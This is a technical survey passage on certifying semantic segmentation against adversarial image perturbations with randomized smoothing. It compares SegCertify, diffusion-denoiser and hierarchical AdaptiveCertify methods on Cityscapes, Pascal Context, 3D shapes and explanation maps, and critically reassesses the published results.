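A Holm-style stepwise version uses the level kα/N for the k smallest p-values and the higher level kα/(N + k − i) for the i-th smallest when i > k. The survey *Type I error rate control for testing many hypotheses* (2010) notes that it never rejects fewer hypotheses than the one-step version. Lehmann and Romano prove that raising any of these levels from the k-th onwards requires further assumptions about how the tests depend on each other.

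Fischer and colleagues report that tolerating a single error brought a large gain on a million artificial components. The gain depends on whether the looser significance level is enough to lower the required number of votes, which must be a whole number. With 100 copies, γ = 0.05 and α = 0.001, it is just enough to lower the requirement from 98 votes to 97, which raises the certified share from 12% to 26%. In the Cityscapes image, tolerating one error doubles the level to 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the starting requirement stays at 98 votes.

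This relaxation has a weakness for segmentation because the locations of the errors are unknown. Neighbouring pixels share their noise, so false certificates may well cluster. 2,097 pixels are enough to cover a 45 × 45 patch, the size of a distant pedestrian, so a budget of 20 pixels is easier to defend.

The false discovery rate is an even looser measure. It is normally defined as the expected proportion of false rejections among all rejections, although Fischer and colleagues describe it as a limit on the expected number of type I errors. Because it averages over the random noise, it gives no joint guarantee for an individual segmentation map. A rate of 0.001 would permit about 2,000 false certificates in every run, or none in 999 runs out of 1,000 and an error at every certified pixel in the remaining run. The usual method of controlling the rate, by Benjamini and Hochberg, is valid only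 for certain kinds of dependence between the tests. A version for arbitrary dependence must divide its levels by about ln N + 0.58, which is 15 for a Cityscapes image.

Lehmann and Romano offer a compromise that limits the proportion of false certificates with high probability. A user could state, with 99.9% confidence, that at most 0.1% of the certified pixels carry false certificates. If nothing is assumed about the dependence between tests, the method divides its significance levels by about 8 in the Cityscapes case. It is better suited to applications that use the map as a whole, such as measuring the area of a region, than to those where a single small object matters.

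### What α covers

SegCertify guarantees that, for any given image, the probability that the noise leads to at least one false certificate is at most α. Over 100 images at α = 0.001, each with its own noise, the probability of at least one false certificate can reach 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. Over 1,000 images it can reach 63%. A few false certificates among hundreds of millions of pixels barely change the certified accuracy averaged over a test set, but a claim that every certificate in the set is valid needs a smaller α.

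To control errors across 100 images, one would test each pixel at α/(100N). A pixel then needs all 100 votes at τ = 0.75, and the minimum number of copies at τ = 0.95 rises from 419 to 509.

The guarantee of Zargarbashi and colleagues holds only on average over many images. Their α, set at 0.05 on ImageNet, limits the average rate at which the low-compute certificate certifies a label that an attack has changed. The guarantee is weaker still because the average also runs over the calibration data, so the rate may exceed α for a particular calibration set.

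Repeating a test on the same image also uses up α. A user who sees too many abstentions cannot simply draw more copies and test again because, as Voráček explains, the first test has already used all of α. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) allows for repeated tests by dividing certification of a single label into s stages, each with fresh copies and a level of α/s. Certification stops as soon as success or failure is clear.

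The idea carries over to segmentation, for example with two stages. The first stage, with 100 copies, still requires 98 votes when its level is halved to α/(2N). The second stage uses fresh noise, so its correction has to cover only the pixels that are still undecided. If these are 7% of the image, 97 votes out of 100 are enough. Stopping early saves less computation than it does for a single label, because each network run labels all pixels and sampling has to continue as long as the user wants to resolve any of them.

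Voráček computes bounds that hold simultaneously at all sample sizes, so the user can stop sampling at any time. One version updates the bound whenever the number of copies doubles, and allows an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)) for the update at 2ᵏ copies. These probabilities add up to at most α, however long the sampling continues.

### Sharper tests and other guarantees

A binomial test with few possible outcomes rarely uses its full error allowance. In the Cityscapes case, the p-value at 98 votes is 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, well under the permitted 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the p-value at 97 votes exceeds that limit. For single labels, Voráček uses the rest of the allowance by adding a random number to the test, and proves that no other confidence interval for such counts does better. Applied to the Cityscapes pixel, the randomized test would always accept 98 votes and would accept 97 in about 15% of cases.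 It would help only slightly when even unanimous votes fail the ordinary test. With 300 copies and τ = 0.95, a pixel on which all copies agree would pass about once in 430 attempts. Another drawback is that identical votes can produce different certified maps.

More recent papers keep Bonferroni's correction or change the guarantee. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies Bonferroni across the classes of a single image to bound the runner-up's share of the votes as well as the leader's, which can give a larger radius. Doing the same at every pixel of a Cityscapes image would require about 40 million intervals, 19 for each pixel. SegCertify avoids this by testing one class per pixel and assuming that all other votes could go to a single other class.

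*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* replaces the N tests with one. The method perturbs the image at random many times, runs the unsmoothed network on each version, and records only the largest scaled deviation among the scores for all pixels and classes. A high quantile of these maxima gives ranges that hold for all scores at once, so no correction for multiple testing is needed. A pixel is certified if the range of its leading class lies above the ranges of all other classes. On 200 Cityscapes images at a radius of 0.17, a simple version of the method left 0.06% of pixels uncertified, against 7% for SegCertify. At a radius of 0.82, the figures were 0.08% and 39%.

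These percentages measure different things. Under the new guarantee, a perturbation drawn uniformly from the permitted range will, with high probability, leave the certified labels unchanged, but an attacker does not draw perturbations at random. Over a full-size image, a random change of size 0.17 typically moves each colour value by about 0.02 of a grey level. A network can easily withstand this even if a deliberately chosen change of the same size would alter many labels. The paper acknowledges that its guarantee differs from SegCertify's and leaves an extension to worst-case distributions for future work.

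## Experiments on images, 3D shapes and explanation maps

In 2021 Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on 100 images each from Cityscapes and Pascal Context. They used the Cityscapes images at their full size of 1024 × 2048 pixels. They resized the Pascal Context images, which are photographs of many kinds of scene, to 480 × 480 pixels and segmented them into 59 classes.

Their base model was HRNet, a widely used segmentation network. They trained it as usual but added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 to the training images. For each test image, they used 10 noisy copies to guess the labels and 100 to test them, with τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001.

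Besides certified accuracy, they reported the mean intersection over union (IoU). For one class, IoU is the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true area, divided by the number in at least one of them. They averaged IoU over all classes and images, so a class with few pixels, such as poles, counts as much as road.

| Full-size images | Cityscapes accuracy | Mean IoU | No answer | Seconds | Pascal accuracy | Mean IoU | No answer | Seconds |
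|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary HRNet, no certificate | 97% | 0.81 | – | 0.5 | 77% | 0.42 | – | 0.2 |
| HRNet trained with noise, no certificate | 91% | 0.57 | – | 0.5 | 53% | 0.18 | – | 0.2 |
| SegCertify, R = 0.17 | 88% | 0.59 | 11% | 93 | 55% | 0.22 | 22% | 19 |

Most of the loss comes from training with noise. On Cityscapes this training lowers accuracy by 6 points, and certification lowers it by another 3. On Pascal Context the training lowers it by 24 points, but certification then raises it by 2, even though the model abstains on a fifth of the pixels. A likely reason is that SegCertify runs the network on noisy images, for which it was trained, while the uncertified row reports its result on clean ones. Abstention can also raise the IoU, because a wrongly labelled pixel no longer enlarges the predicted area once the model abstains on it.

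Results are much worse when the network is trained without noise. In *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) ran SegCertify on an ordinary HRNet with the same settings. Certified accuracy on full-size Cityscapes images fell to 18%, yet the model abstained on only 8% of pixels, so roughly three quarters of the pixels got a certificate for a wrong label. (This is approximate because accuracy leaves out pixels of unused classes, such as the bonnet of the camera car, while the abstention rate apparently includes them.) The noise led the network to make the same mistakes in almost every copy, and the test certifies a stable label whether or not it is correct.

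Computing p-values took about 30 of the 93 seconds per Cityscapes image, and running the network took nearly all the rest. Fischer and colleagues also tried averaging the network's output over six image sizes and their mirror images. This took 1,041 seconds per image and left certified accuracy at 88%. Consistency training, which penalises the network for producing different outputs on different noisy copies of an image, took less computation and raised the certified mean IoU from 0.59 to 0.63 at full size, with no change in accuracy.

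### Why a smaller image is easier to certify

A segmentation network can also work on a shrunken image, after which the program enlarges the result to the original size. Engineers normally do this to save time. For certified segmentation it turned out to matter far more, as these Cityscapes results show (certified accuracy, with the share of pixels left without an answer in brackets):

| Noise σ | R | Full size | Three-quarter size | Half size | Quarter size |
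|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% (11%) | 88% (9%) | 88% (6%) | 84% (7%) |
| 0.33 | 0.22 | 78% (20%) | 86% (12%) | 87% (8%) | 84% (9%) |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 34% (40%) | 64% (31%) | 86% (10%) | 82% (13%) |

At σ = 0.50, the noise is twice as strong as in training, and the network fails on full-size images. Halving their height and width raises certified accuracy from 34% to 86%. Fischer and colleagues explain that resizing acts as a natural denoising step.

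Resizing can average each block of 2 × 2 pixels. The four pixels usually show nearly the same colour, so the average preserves it. Their noise is independent, so averaging divides its standard deviation by √4 = 2, from 0.50 to 0.25, the level for which the network was trained. Other resizing rules remove somewhat different amounts of noise. Shrinking the image further removes small objects along with the noise. At quarter size, even the ordinary network's mean IoU on clean images drops from 0.81 to 0.60.

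The certificate still applies to the full-size image. Smoothing treats the base model as a black box, so every step after the noise is added, including the shrinking and enlarging, counts as part of the base model.

On half-size images, SegCertify also loses little accuracy at larger radii. With σ = 0.50, 500 copies and τ = 0.95, it correctly certified 82% of Cityscapes pixels at a radius of 0.82, four percentage points less than at 0.34, and took 229 seconds per image. Shrinking helped less on Pascal Context, where the images are already small. At σ = 0.50, certified accuracy there was 17% at full size, 36% at half size and 23% at quarter size.

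### A diffusion model as denoiser

If shrinking the image helps because it removes noise, a network built to remove noise might help more. Laousy and colleagues tried this with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Such a model learns by looking at images mixed with known amounts of noise. At timestep t the mixture is

xₜ = √βₜ · x + √(1 − βₜ) · z,

where x is a clean image, z is standard Gaussian noise and βₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises to 1,000. To generate a picture, one starts from pure noise and lets the model remove it step by step. To clean a noisy photograph, one can start partway.

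Their method, DenoiseCertify, handles each noisy copy as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image, as in ordinary smoothing.
2. Find the timestep t at which (1 − βₜ)/βₜ = σ².
3. Multiply the noisy image by √βₜ.
4. Run the diffusion model once, and take its estimate of the clean image.
5. Give this estimate to an ordinary segmentation network and count its labels as votes.

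Steps 2 and 3 are needed because smoothing adds noise to the full-strength image, whereas the diffusion model expects a weakened one. After the multiplication, the noise has standard deviation √βₜ · σ, and the choice of t makes this equal to √(1 − βₜ). For σ = 0.5, βₜ is 0.8, so the method multiplies the image by √0.8 ≈ 0.894, leaving noise with a standard deviation of √0.2 ≈ 0.447.

SegCertify's test and correction then apply to the votes without modification. The denoiser is part of the base model, so the guarantee would hold even if the denoising were poor, though fewer pixels would pass the test.

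The main attraction of adding a denoiser is that it requires no retraining. Laousy and colleagues used a public diffusion model with 552 million parameters, trained on ImageNet, to denoise images for public segmentation networks trained on clean images. With the ordinary HRNet on Cityscapes at σ = 0.25, the denoiser raised certified accuracy from 18% to 58% at full size, from 48% to 74% at half size and from 34% to 78% at quarter size. It also increased the running time for a full-size image from 93 to 131 seconds.

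#### The 256 × 256 limit

Accuracy is best at quarter size because the denoiser accepts only images of 256 × 256 pixels. A Cityscapes image must shrink to a quarter of its height and an eighth of its width, which leaves one pixel in 32. The program then stretches the denoised image back before segmentation. A pole four pixels wide occupies half a pixel in the shrunken image, and enlarging the image does not restore the lost detail. This does little harm to a segmentation network that works at 256 × 512 pixels, but a network designed for sharp full-size images receives blurred ones. On Pascal Context, the best size for the same network was 240 × 240, again close to the denoiser's input size.

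Shrinking also disrupts the match between σ and the timestep, a problem the paper does not discuss. Certifying the full-size image requires adding the noise before shrinking, and shrinking then averages part of that noise away. The denoiser therefore receives a cleaner image than its timestep implies and may remove real detail along with the noise.

#### One step or many

Laousy and colleagues compared running the image generator for one step with running it for many small steps, as is normal, using a large vision transformer as the segmentation network. On Cityscapes, going from one step to many lowered certified accuracy from 77% to 70% at σ = 0.25, from 65% to 52% at σ = 0.5 and from 47% to 29% at σ = 1.0. The pattern was the same on Pascal Context.

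When denoising in a single step, the model estimates roughly the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noise, so the result is blurred but stays near the original. Over many steps, it adds particular details and builds on them, as it would when generating a new picture. In one example, a flower pot and a person reading disappeared from the photograph, and the furniture changed shape. The added details can also differ between noisy copies, which splits the votes. At σ = 1.0, the multi-step version also needs 258 runs of the denoiser per copy instead of one.

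### How well the 21-point gain holds up

Laousy and colleagues report a mean improvement of 21 points in accuracy over earlier methods. This matches the average of six gaps between the denoiser with the vision transformer and SegCertify on full-size images. The table gives these results, along with SegCertify's best result at any single image size from the 2021 paper. All results use 100 copies and τ = 0.75.

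| Collection | σ | R | SegCertify, full size | SegCertify, best size | Denoiser and transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 88% | 77% |
| Cityscapes | 0.50 | 0.34 | 34% | 86% | 65% |
| Cityscapes | 1.00 | 0.67 | 6% | not reported | 47% |
| Pascal Context | 0.25 | 0.17 | 55% | 55% | 67% |
| Pascal Context | 0.50 | 0.34 | 17% | 36% | 54% |
| Pascal Context | 1.00 | 0.67 | 8% | not reported | 28% |

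The six gaps at full size run from −11 to +41 points and average 21.7. The large gaps all occur at σ = 0.50 and σ = 1.00, where SegCertify had to use a network trained for σ = 0.25, whereas the denoiser adjusts its timestep to the noise. The comparison therefore mostly measures how a network performs under two or four times the noise it was trained for. Fischer and colleagues showed in 2021 that halving the image size recovers much of the lost performance.

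Compared with SegCertify at its best size, the denoiser is 11 and 21 points behind on Cityscapes and 12 and 18 points ahead on Pascal Context. These are the only four gaps that can be computed, and they average to about zero.

SegCertify has no matching result for σ = 1.00 at a smaller size, but the two methods can be compared by radius. At radius 0.67, the denoiser certifies 47% of Cityscapes pixels correctly. SegCertify at half size certifies 82% at the larger radius of 0.82, using σ = 0.50, a higher threshold and five times as many copies. On Pascal Context, the denoiser certifies 28% at radius 0.67 and SegCertify certifies 30% at radius 0.82.

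The denoiser's lead on Pascal Context comes partly from a better segmentation network. On clean images, the transformer labels 85% of pixels correctly and the ordinary HRNet labels 77%. With HRNet, the denoiser's best result at radius 0.17 is 56%, one point above SegCertify. At radius 0.34 it reaches 43%, while SegCertify with σ = 0.33 and 300 copies reaches 51% at the larger radius of 0.42.

The denoiser's advantage is therefore that it makes ordinary networks certifiable without retraining, including very large ones that would take a lot of compute to retrain with noise. The claim of a general 21-point gain does not hold when the method is compared with SegCertify at half size.

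### Results from 2024 to 2026

Cityscapes is a favourable test for SegCertify, which abstained more often on three other image collections when Anani and colleagues reran it in 2024 on 200 images from each of the four. At radius 0.22 it abstained on 14% of pixels in Cityscapes, 27% in ACDC (street scenes in adverse conditions), 31% in Pascal Context and 28% in COCO-Stuff (both varied sets of photographs). At radius 0.52 the rates were 22%, 39%, 46% and 41%.

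Massena and colleagues repeated the Cityscapes test in December 2025 with images of 1024 × 1024 pixels and a different network, DeepLabV3. At radius 0.17, SegCertify reached a certified accuracy of 84.8% with 120 network runs per image, but only 38.9% with 60 runs. Their Lipschitz network, which is much faster, reached 77.3%.

The limit on unanimous votes explains most of this drop. At σ = 0.2, a radius of 0.17 requires τ = 0.80, and with about a million pixels, even a unanimous vote passes only with at least 95 copies. With 60 copies, σ = 0.4 is the lowest noise level Massena and colleagues tried that can certify this radius, and they used it for that run. Doubling the noise lowered the score by more than 45 points. Using fewer copies to save time may therefore mean adding more noise to the image.

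Work on denoisers has continued mainly for classifiers that give one label per image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still uses a diffusion model to build its base classifiers. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) identifies a weakness that probably affects segmentation too. The diffusion model estimates the noise slightly wrong, so the cleaned images differ from those the classifier was trained on. Training the classifier to withstand such errors improved certified accuracy on three classification benchmarks, including ImageNet, but loses part of the convenience of using an unmodified network. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) outperforms classical smoothing with far less computation than a diffusion denoiser needs.

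None of these papers tests a newer denoiser or a large general-purpose segmentation model on Cityscapes. Among the results above, the best certified accuracies on Cityscapes are still those from 2021: 89% at radius 0.17, with consistency training and half-size images, and 82% at radius 0.82. On Pascal Context, the best at radius 0.17 is the denoiser's 67%, from 2023. A denoiser that works at full resolution would remove the 2023 method's most obvious handicap, and Laousy and colleagues believed that one that could enlarge images to very high resolutions would improve their results further.

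### Labelling the parts of 3D shapes

SegCertify works with any model that outputs many labels, so the inputs don't have to be images. Fischer and colleagues also tested it on ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models of objects such as chairs and aeroplanes. Each input is a cloud of 2,048 points on an object's surface, and the network labels each point with the part it belongs to, such as the leg or seat of a chair. They scaled every object so that the point furthest from its centre is at distance 1.

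Because the noise moves the points, a certificate at radius 0.17 covers any attack that moves a single point by less than 0.17, or all 2,048 points by up to 0.0037 each.

Some of the tested networks receive only the positions of the points, and others also receive the normals, the directions the surface faces at each point. When trained without noise, the first kind reaches 90% accuracy and the second 91%. The results below use τ = 0.75 and 1,000 copies, and each network was trained at the noise level of its test.

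| Input | σ | R | Accuracy without certificate | Certified accuracy | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions only | 0.25 | 0.17 | 81% | 62% | 32% |
| Positions and normals | 0.25 | 0.17 | 86% | 78% | 16% |
| Positions only | 0.50 | 0.34 | 70% | 47% | 44% |
| Positions and normals | 0.50 | 0.34 | 78% | 67% | 21% |

Certification reduces accuracy more on point clouds than on street scenes, even with ten times as many noisy copies. Noise in an image changes a pixel's colour but not its place, and the surrounding pixels still show where the road ends. In a point cloud, noise changes the positions themselves, which are the information the model uses to label the points. Noise with σ = 0.25 in each of three directions typically moves a point by about 0.43, nearly half the distance from the centre to the furthest point. In some copies, a point from a chair's leg can land in the seat,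 where "seat" is a sensible label, so the votes for that point split.

This also changes how accuracy falls as the radius grows. In street scenes, raising the threshold τ barely lowers accuracy until the number of copies is too small to certify it. In point clouds, the vote shares vary widely, so each increase in τ leaves more points uncertified. With normals and σ = 0.25, certified accuracy falls from 78% at τ = 0.75 to 62% at τ = 0.95 and 39% at τ = 0.99. The last two settings took 10,000 copies and about 500 seconds per object.

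The normals help because the noise doesn't change them, so the network always has some clean information about each point. For the same reason, the certificate covers only attacks that don't change the normals. On a real scanned surface, moving points would usually change the normals too, because software computes them from the positions.

Fischer and colleagues also tested random rotations of the whole object instead of moving individual points. With noise of σ = 0.125 on three rotation angles, the model certified 69% of points correctly at a radius of 0.085, or about 5 degrees. At σ = 0.25, it certified 61% at twice that radius. The theorem behind these results assumes that two rotations in a row equal one rotation by the sum of their angles. This is true for rotations about one axis but not in general for rotations about three, and the paper does not address this. The results are therefore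 weaker evidence than those for moved points.

### Certifying explanation maps

An explanation map, or attribution map, shows which pixels of an image most influenced a classifier's answer. Doctors or engineers may use one to check whether a network relied on the tumour or on a label in the corner of the scan. These maps are as fragile as segmentations. A change to the image that is too small to see can greatly alter the map without changing the classifier's answer.

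*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) turns an attribution map, which gives every pixel a score, into a segmentation. The method labels the top K% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant", so SegCertify can treat this as a two-class task. SegCertify makes noisy copies of the image, computes a new map for each copy, and counts how often each pixel is in the top K%. It then certifies each pixel as important or unimportant, or abstains.

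Ranking the scores discards their size but makes methods with very different scales comparable. Earlier certificates for explanations gave one number per image, a bound on how similar the maps before and after an attack must be, so users could not tell which parts of the map to trust.

The experiments cover 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet classifiers (four convolutional networks and one vision transformer). They use 100 images of 224 × 224 pixels that two of the networks had classified with high confidence. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, the radius is 0.10. With 100 copies and α = 0.001, a pixel needs 96 matching votes under Bonferroni's correction, slightly fewer than for Cityscapes because these images have fewer pixels.

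The 12 methods fall into three families, and the differences between them are large:

- Five methods send a signal backwards through the network to the input. For four of them, which rely on gradients, almost no pixels could be certified at the input layer. The fifth, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes relevance back by fixed rules and did far better.
- Five methods read the activity of an inner layer, as Grad-CAM does. Their coarse maps were fairly stable at the network's last layer.
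- Two methods cover parts of the image and watch how the answer changes. RISE, which uses many random masks, had the highest share of certified pixels at the input layer. Occlusion, which slides one mask across the image in a fixed pattern, was much less stable there.

RISE already averages over many random versions of the image, which is close to smoothing, so its lead is no surprise.

An explanation can have a high share of certified pixels and still be poor. At the last layer, two of the gradient methods had the most certified pixels because, on one network, they produced almost the same grid pattern for every image. To detect this, the researchers pasted four images of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid, asked for an explanation of one class, and measured what share of the certified important pixels fell in the correct quarter. The two gradient methods scored about as well as chance,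 while LRP, RISE and Occlusion scored nearly perfectly when K was 10%. At the input layer, deleting the certified important pixels of LRP and RISE made the classifier's confidence drop fastest. The researchers conclude that LRP and RISE offer the best balance, although they did not apply LRP to the transformer.

A small K can also make the share of certified pixels misleadingly high. Suppose a method ranked the pixels at random in every noisy copy. With K = 50%, each pixel would be important half the time, and no pixels would be certified. With K = 5%, each pixel would be unimportant 95% of the time, and about 44% of them would get the 96 votes needed for a certificate. At small K, only the pixels certified as important are very informative about the method.

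## Certifying a broader class when the exact class is unstable

Suppose a network labels one pixel of a distant van in 100 noisy copies of a street scene, and the votes are 58 for car, 41 for truck and 1 for building. SegCertify returns no answer, because neither car nor truck has the 98 votes it requires at τ = 0.75. But 99 of the votes are for some kind of vehicle, so AdaptiveCertify, which Anani and colleagues published in 2024, would certify the label "vehicle".

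In 40 images from each of four collections, some of the combinations of classes that compete most often at unstable pixels are closely related, such as clouds and "other sky", or dirt, grass, gravel, sand and "other ground". Building and person are also among the most frequent combinations, though they have little in common except that both are obstacles. The label "obstacle" is enough for a car to brake, but it doesn't distinguish a building from a person who might step into the road.

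In some fields, confusion between distant classes is the main problem. *H²EDL* (2026) tested classifiers on a hierarchy of skin lesions and found that 70–74% of the errors in the exact class came from a single four-way decision at the top. This suggests that a broader label would help less there than in street scenes, although the study measured errors on clean images, not split votes under noise.

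### The algorithm

AdaptiveCertify needs a user-supplied hierarchy of classes, with the exact classes at level 0. In the Cityscapes hierarchy, "bus" falls under "vehicle" at level 1, which falls under "dynamic obstacle" at level 2. Each class has at most one parent. The method never uses the top class, "everything", because certifying it would give the user no information.

1. Run the network on 10 noisy copies and average the scores, between 0 and 1, that it gives each class at every pixel.
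2. At each pixel, take the class with the highest average as the guess, and compute the gap between the two highest averages.
3. Choose a level from the gap. The smaller the gap, the broader the level.
4. Replace the guess with the class above it at the chosen level.
5. Run the network on 100 fresh copies and convert every vote to the pixel's level, so that a vote for truck becomes a vote for vehicle.
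6. Test whether the share of the converted guess exceeds τ, correct for the number of pixels, and return "no answer" where the test fails.

The radius is still σΦ⁻¹(τ), since the conversion in step 5 simply counts as part of the base model.

On Cityscapes, a pixel keeps its exact class if the gap is above 0.25 and moves to level 1 if the gap is smaller. Except in an exact tie, the method never uses levels 2 and 3 there, so votes split between building and person still end in abstention. On the other three collections, it also uses level 2 but never level 3.

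### Why abstention can only fall

Every vote for "car" also counts as a vote for "vehicle", so the broader class has at least as many votes and an equal or lower p-value. Each pixel is still tested only once, so the number of tests does not change. A pixel that would pass as "car" therefore also passes as "vehicle". This is guaranteed when both methods use the same noisy copies and initial guess, but separate runs can differ slightly by chance.

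However, AdaptiveCertify gives some pixels a broader label even though their exact label could be certified. If the network scores car at 0.55 and truck at 0.40 in every copy, car wins all 100 votes and SegCertify certifies it. AdaptiveCertify returns "vehicle" because the gap between the two scores is only 0.15.

When the classes are nested, the level can be chosen from the test votes without invalidating the test. Anani and colleagues choose it from separate copies because they hold that using the test votes would invalidate the test. Suppose the procedure returned the most specific class with enough votes, so that it returned car if car had at least 98, otherwise vehicle if vehicle did, and so on upwards. A certificate is false if the true share of its class is τ or less. Among the guess and the classes above it, let v be the broadest whose true share is τ or less. Whenever the procedure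 returns a false certificate, v also has at least 98 votes, because it includes all the votes of the returned class. That happens with probability at most α/N, the same bound as for a single test.

This variant would need no thresholds for the gap, and with the same guesses it would keep every exact label that SegCertify certifies. It would also label pixels that AdaptiveCertify assigns to level 0 and then leaves unlabelled. The published experiments do not include it.

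### Rerunning the method on an attacked image

Anani and colleagues state that each certified class stays the same under every image change of size up to R. As with SegCertify, the attacked image may instead get "no answer". AdaptiveCertify has a further difficulty because its proof keeps each pixel at the level chosen on the clean image, while a deployed system recomputes the levels from the image it receives. An attack may therefore change a pixel's level by changing the gap between its two highest scores.

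Suppose the van pixel's true shares are 0.58 for car and 0.41 for truck. At τ = 0.75, a change of size R can raise the share of car to at most 0.81. If the change also widens the gap beyond 0.25, the answer can change from "vehicle" to "car". The share of truck can rise only to 0.67, which is below τ, so the answer cannot become "truck".

The new answer must always be compatible with the old one. If the ideal model returns some class on the attacked image, that class has a share above τ there. By the worst-case formula for a single label, it then had more than half of the votes on the clean image. So did "vehicle". Two classes that each hold more than half of the votes must have at least one exact class in common, and in a hierarchy with single parents, one of them must then contain the other. The attacked pixel can therefore come back as:

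- "vehicle";
- a narrower class that already had a majority on the clean image;
- a broader class, such as "dynamic obstacle";
- no answer.

The pixel cannot be labeled "road" or "human". When votes are sampled, this holds for all certified pixels at once with probability at least 1 − 2α, because either of the two runs may contain a false certificate. The argument depends only on vote shares, so it also applies to the variant that returns the most specific class that passes.

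The rule of one parent per class matters because if "bicycle" belonged to both "vehicle" and "vulnerable road user", an attack could switch the answer from one to the other. A program might react to these two classes quite differently, even though they overlap.

A program that uses these labels should therefore treat each one as a set of possible exact classes. If it checks only for "car", an attacker may be able to hide a car by making its label less specific. A user who needs stable names can fix one level for the whole image in advance, so that a certified label either stays the same or disappears.

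### Certified Information Gain

Certified accuracy is a poor score for this method, because labelling every pixel with a very broad class would push it close to 100%. Anani and colleagues instead propose Certified Information Gain (CIG). If the certified class v contains the correct exact class, the pixel scores

CIG = 1 − ln G(v) / ln |Y|,

where G(v) is the number of exact classes that v covers and |Y| is the number of exact classes in total. A wrong label or an abstention scores 0, and the score for an image is the average over its pixels.

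Cityscapes has 19 classes, six of which are vehicles. A correct "vehicle" label scores 1 − ln 6 / ln 19, or about 0.39. A correct "human" label, which covers person and rider, scores 0.76, and a correct exact label scores 1. If a method gives only exact labels, CIG equals certified accuracy.

The logarithm comes from older work on hierarchical classifiers. *Combining Deep Universal Features, Semantic Attributes, and Hierarchical Classification for Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) uses the same formula without dividing by ln |Y|. Counting exact classes is better than counting levels because, as *Revisiting Hierarchical Text Classification* (2024) explains, two classes at the same depth can leave very different amounts of doubt, since one may have many descendants and the other none.

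The score still depends on how finely a dataset divides its classes. If Cityscapes split "car" into five types, it would have 23 classes, ten of them vehicles, and a correct "vehicle" label would score 0.27 instead of 0.39, though the guarantee would be just as useful to a driver. CIG also treats all exact classes as equally likely. On a street where nearly every vehicle is a car, "vehicle" leaves much less doubt about the exact class than a score of 0.39 suggests.

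CIG also doesn't depend on how the label will be used. Anani and colleagues give the example of a car that has to determine whether a group of pixels is drivable. A certified "vehicle" label is as useful as a certified "truck" label for that purpose, but almost useless for counting buses. The natural approach for the car is to merge the 19 classes into "drivable" and "not drivable" and certify those two directly.

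A user can also state a requirement instead of accepting fixed weights. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) describes an earlier algorithm, DARTS, which looks for the most specific classifier that meets a chosen accuracy. That work concerns accuracy without an attacker, but the same approach would suit certification. The user would set the share of pixels that must be certified, and the method would make the labels as specific as it can while meeting that requirement.

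### Results on four collections

Anani and colleagues compared the two methods on 200 images from each collection, using networks trained with noise of σ = 0.25. For ACDC, which contains street scenes in bad weather and at night, they reused the Cityscapes network to test the method in unfamiliar conditions. The table shows SegCertify's result first and AdaptiveCertify's second. Results for the smaller radius use σ = 0.25 and 100 copies, and those for the larger radius use σ = 0.50 and 500 copies.

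| Collection | Exact classes | No answer, R = 0.17 | CIG, R = 0.17 | No answer, R = 0.82 | CIG, R = 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 19 | 7% → 5% | 0.89 → 0.90 | 39% → 28% | 0.36 → 0.40 |
| ACDC | 19 | 21% → 16% | 0.67 → 0.68 | 39% → 31% | 0.22 → 0.24 |
| PASCAL-Context | 59 | 20% → 16% | 0.57 → 0.58 | 59% → 55% | 0.12 → 0.13 |
| COCO-Stuff | 171 | 20% → 13% | 0.58 → 0.60 | 61% → 50% | 0.26 → 0.29 |

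Abstention falls clearly, but CIG barely changes at the smaller radius. Under the CIG formula, correctly labeling an extra 2% of Cityscapes pixels as "vehicle" adds only 0.02 × 0.39, or about 0.008, to the score.

Large, common classes make the benefit look smaller. "Road", for example, has no broader class in the hierarchy, so its results are the same under both methods. When every class counts equally, abstention on Cityscapes at radius 0.17 falls from 21% to 16%. The largest gain for a single class was for motorcycles in ACDC, where the share of certified pixels rose by 38 percentage points with AdaptiveCertify in a test with 900 copies.

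Anani and colleagues also separated pixels near object boundaries from the rest by marking a band around every change of label in the correct segmentation. In their example Cityscapes street scene, AdaptiveCertify left far fewer pixels unlabeled than SegCertify, both at boundaries and elsewhere. A broader class can help at the edge between a car and a truck, but not where a car meets the road, because the only class that covers both is "everything".

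### How much depends on the hierarchy and the thresholds

A search over more than 60 settings selected the gap thresholds with the highest CIG on the first 100 test images of each collection. The table gives results for the first 200, so half of those images were probably used for both tuning and testing. The search set only three thresholds, so it cannot have fitted the images very closely. But a gain of 0.01 in CIG is small enough that a test on separate images would have been worthwhile. The certificates are valid for any thresholds.

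The score also affects how readily the method gives up exact labels. A group of six classes scores 0.39 on Cityscapes but 0.65 on COCO-Stuff, because COCO-Stuff has more classes. The search therefore gave a threshold of 0.7 on COCO-Stuff, compared with 0.25 on Cityscapes. At that higher threshold, a COCO-Stuff pixel with average scores of 0.80 and 0.15 gets a broader label, even though its exact class may well have been stable. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (2025) similarly derives a separate best decision rule for each way of scoring ordinary hierarchical classifiers. Anyone with priorities other than CIG should choose the thresholds again.

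Certifying every pixel at a fixed level (1, 2 or 3) produced more certificates than AdaptiveCertify but a lower CIG, on both Cityscapes and ACDC. A user who mainly wants few uncertified pixels may prefer a fixed level, which also keeps the class names stable under attack.

### Later work

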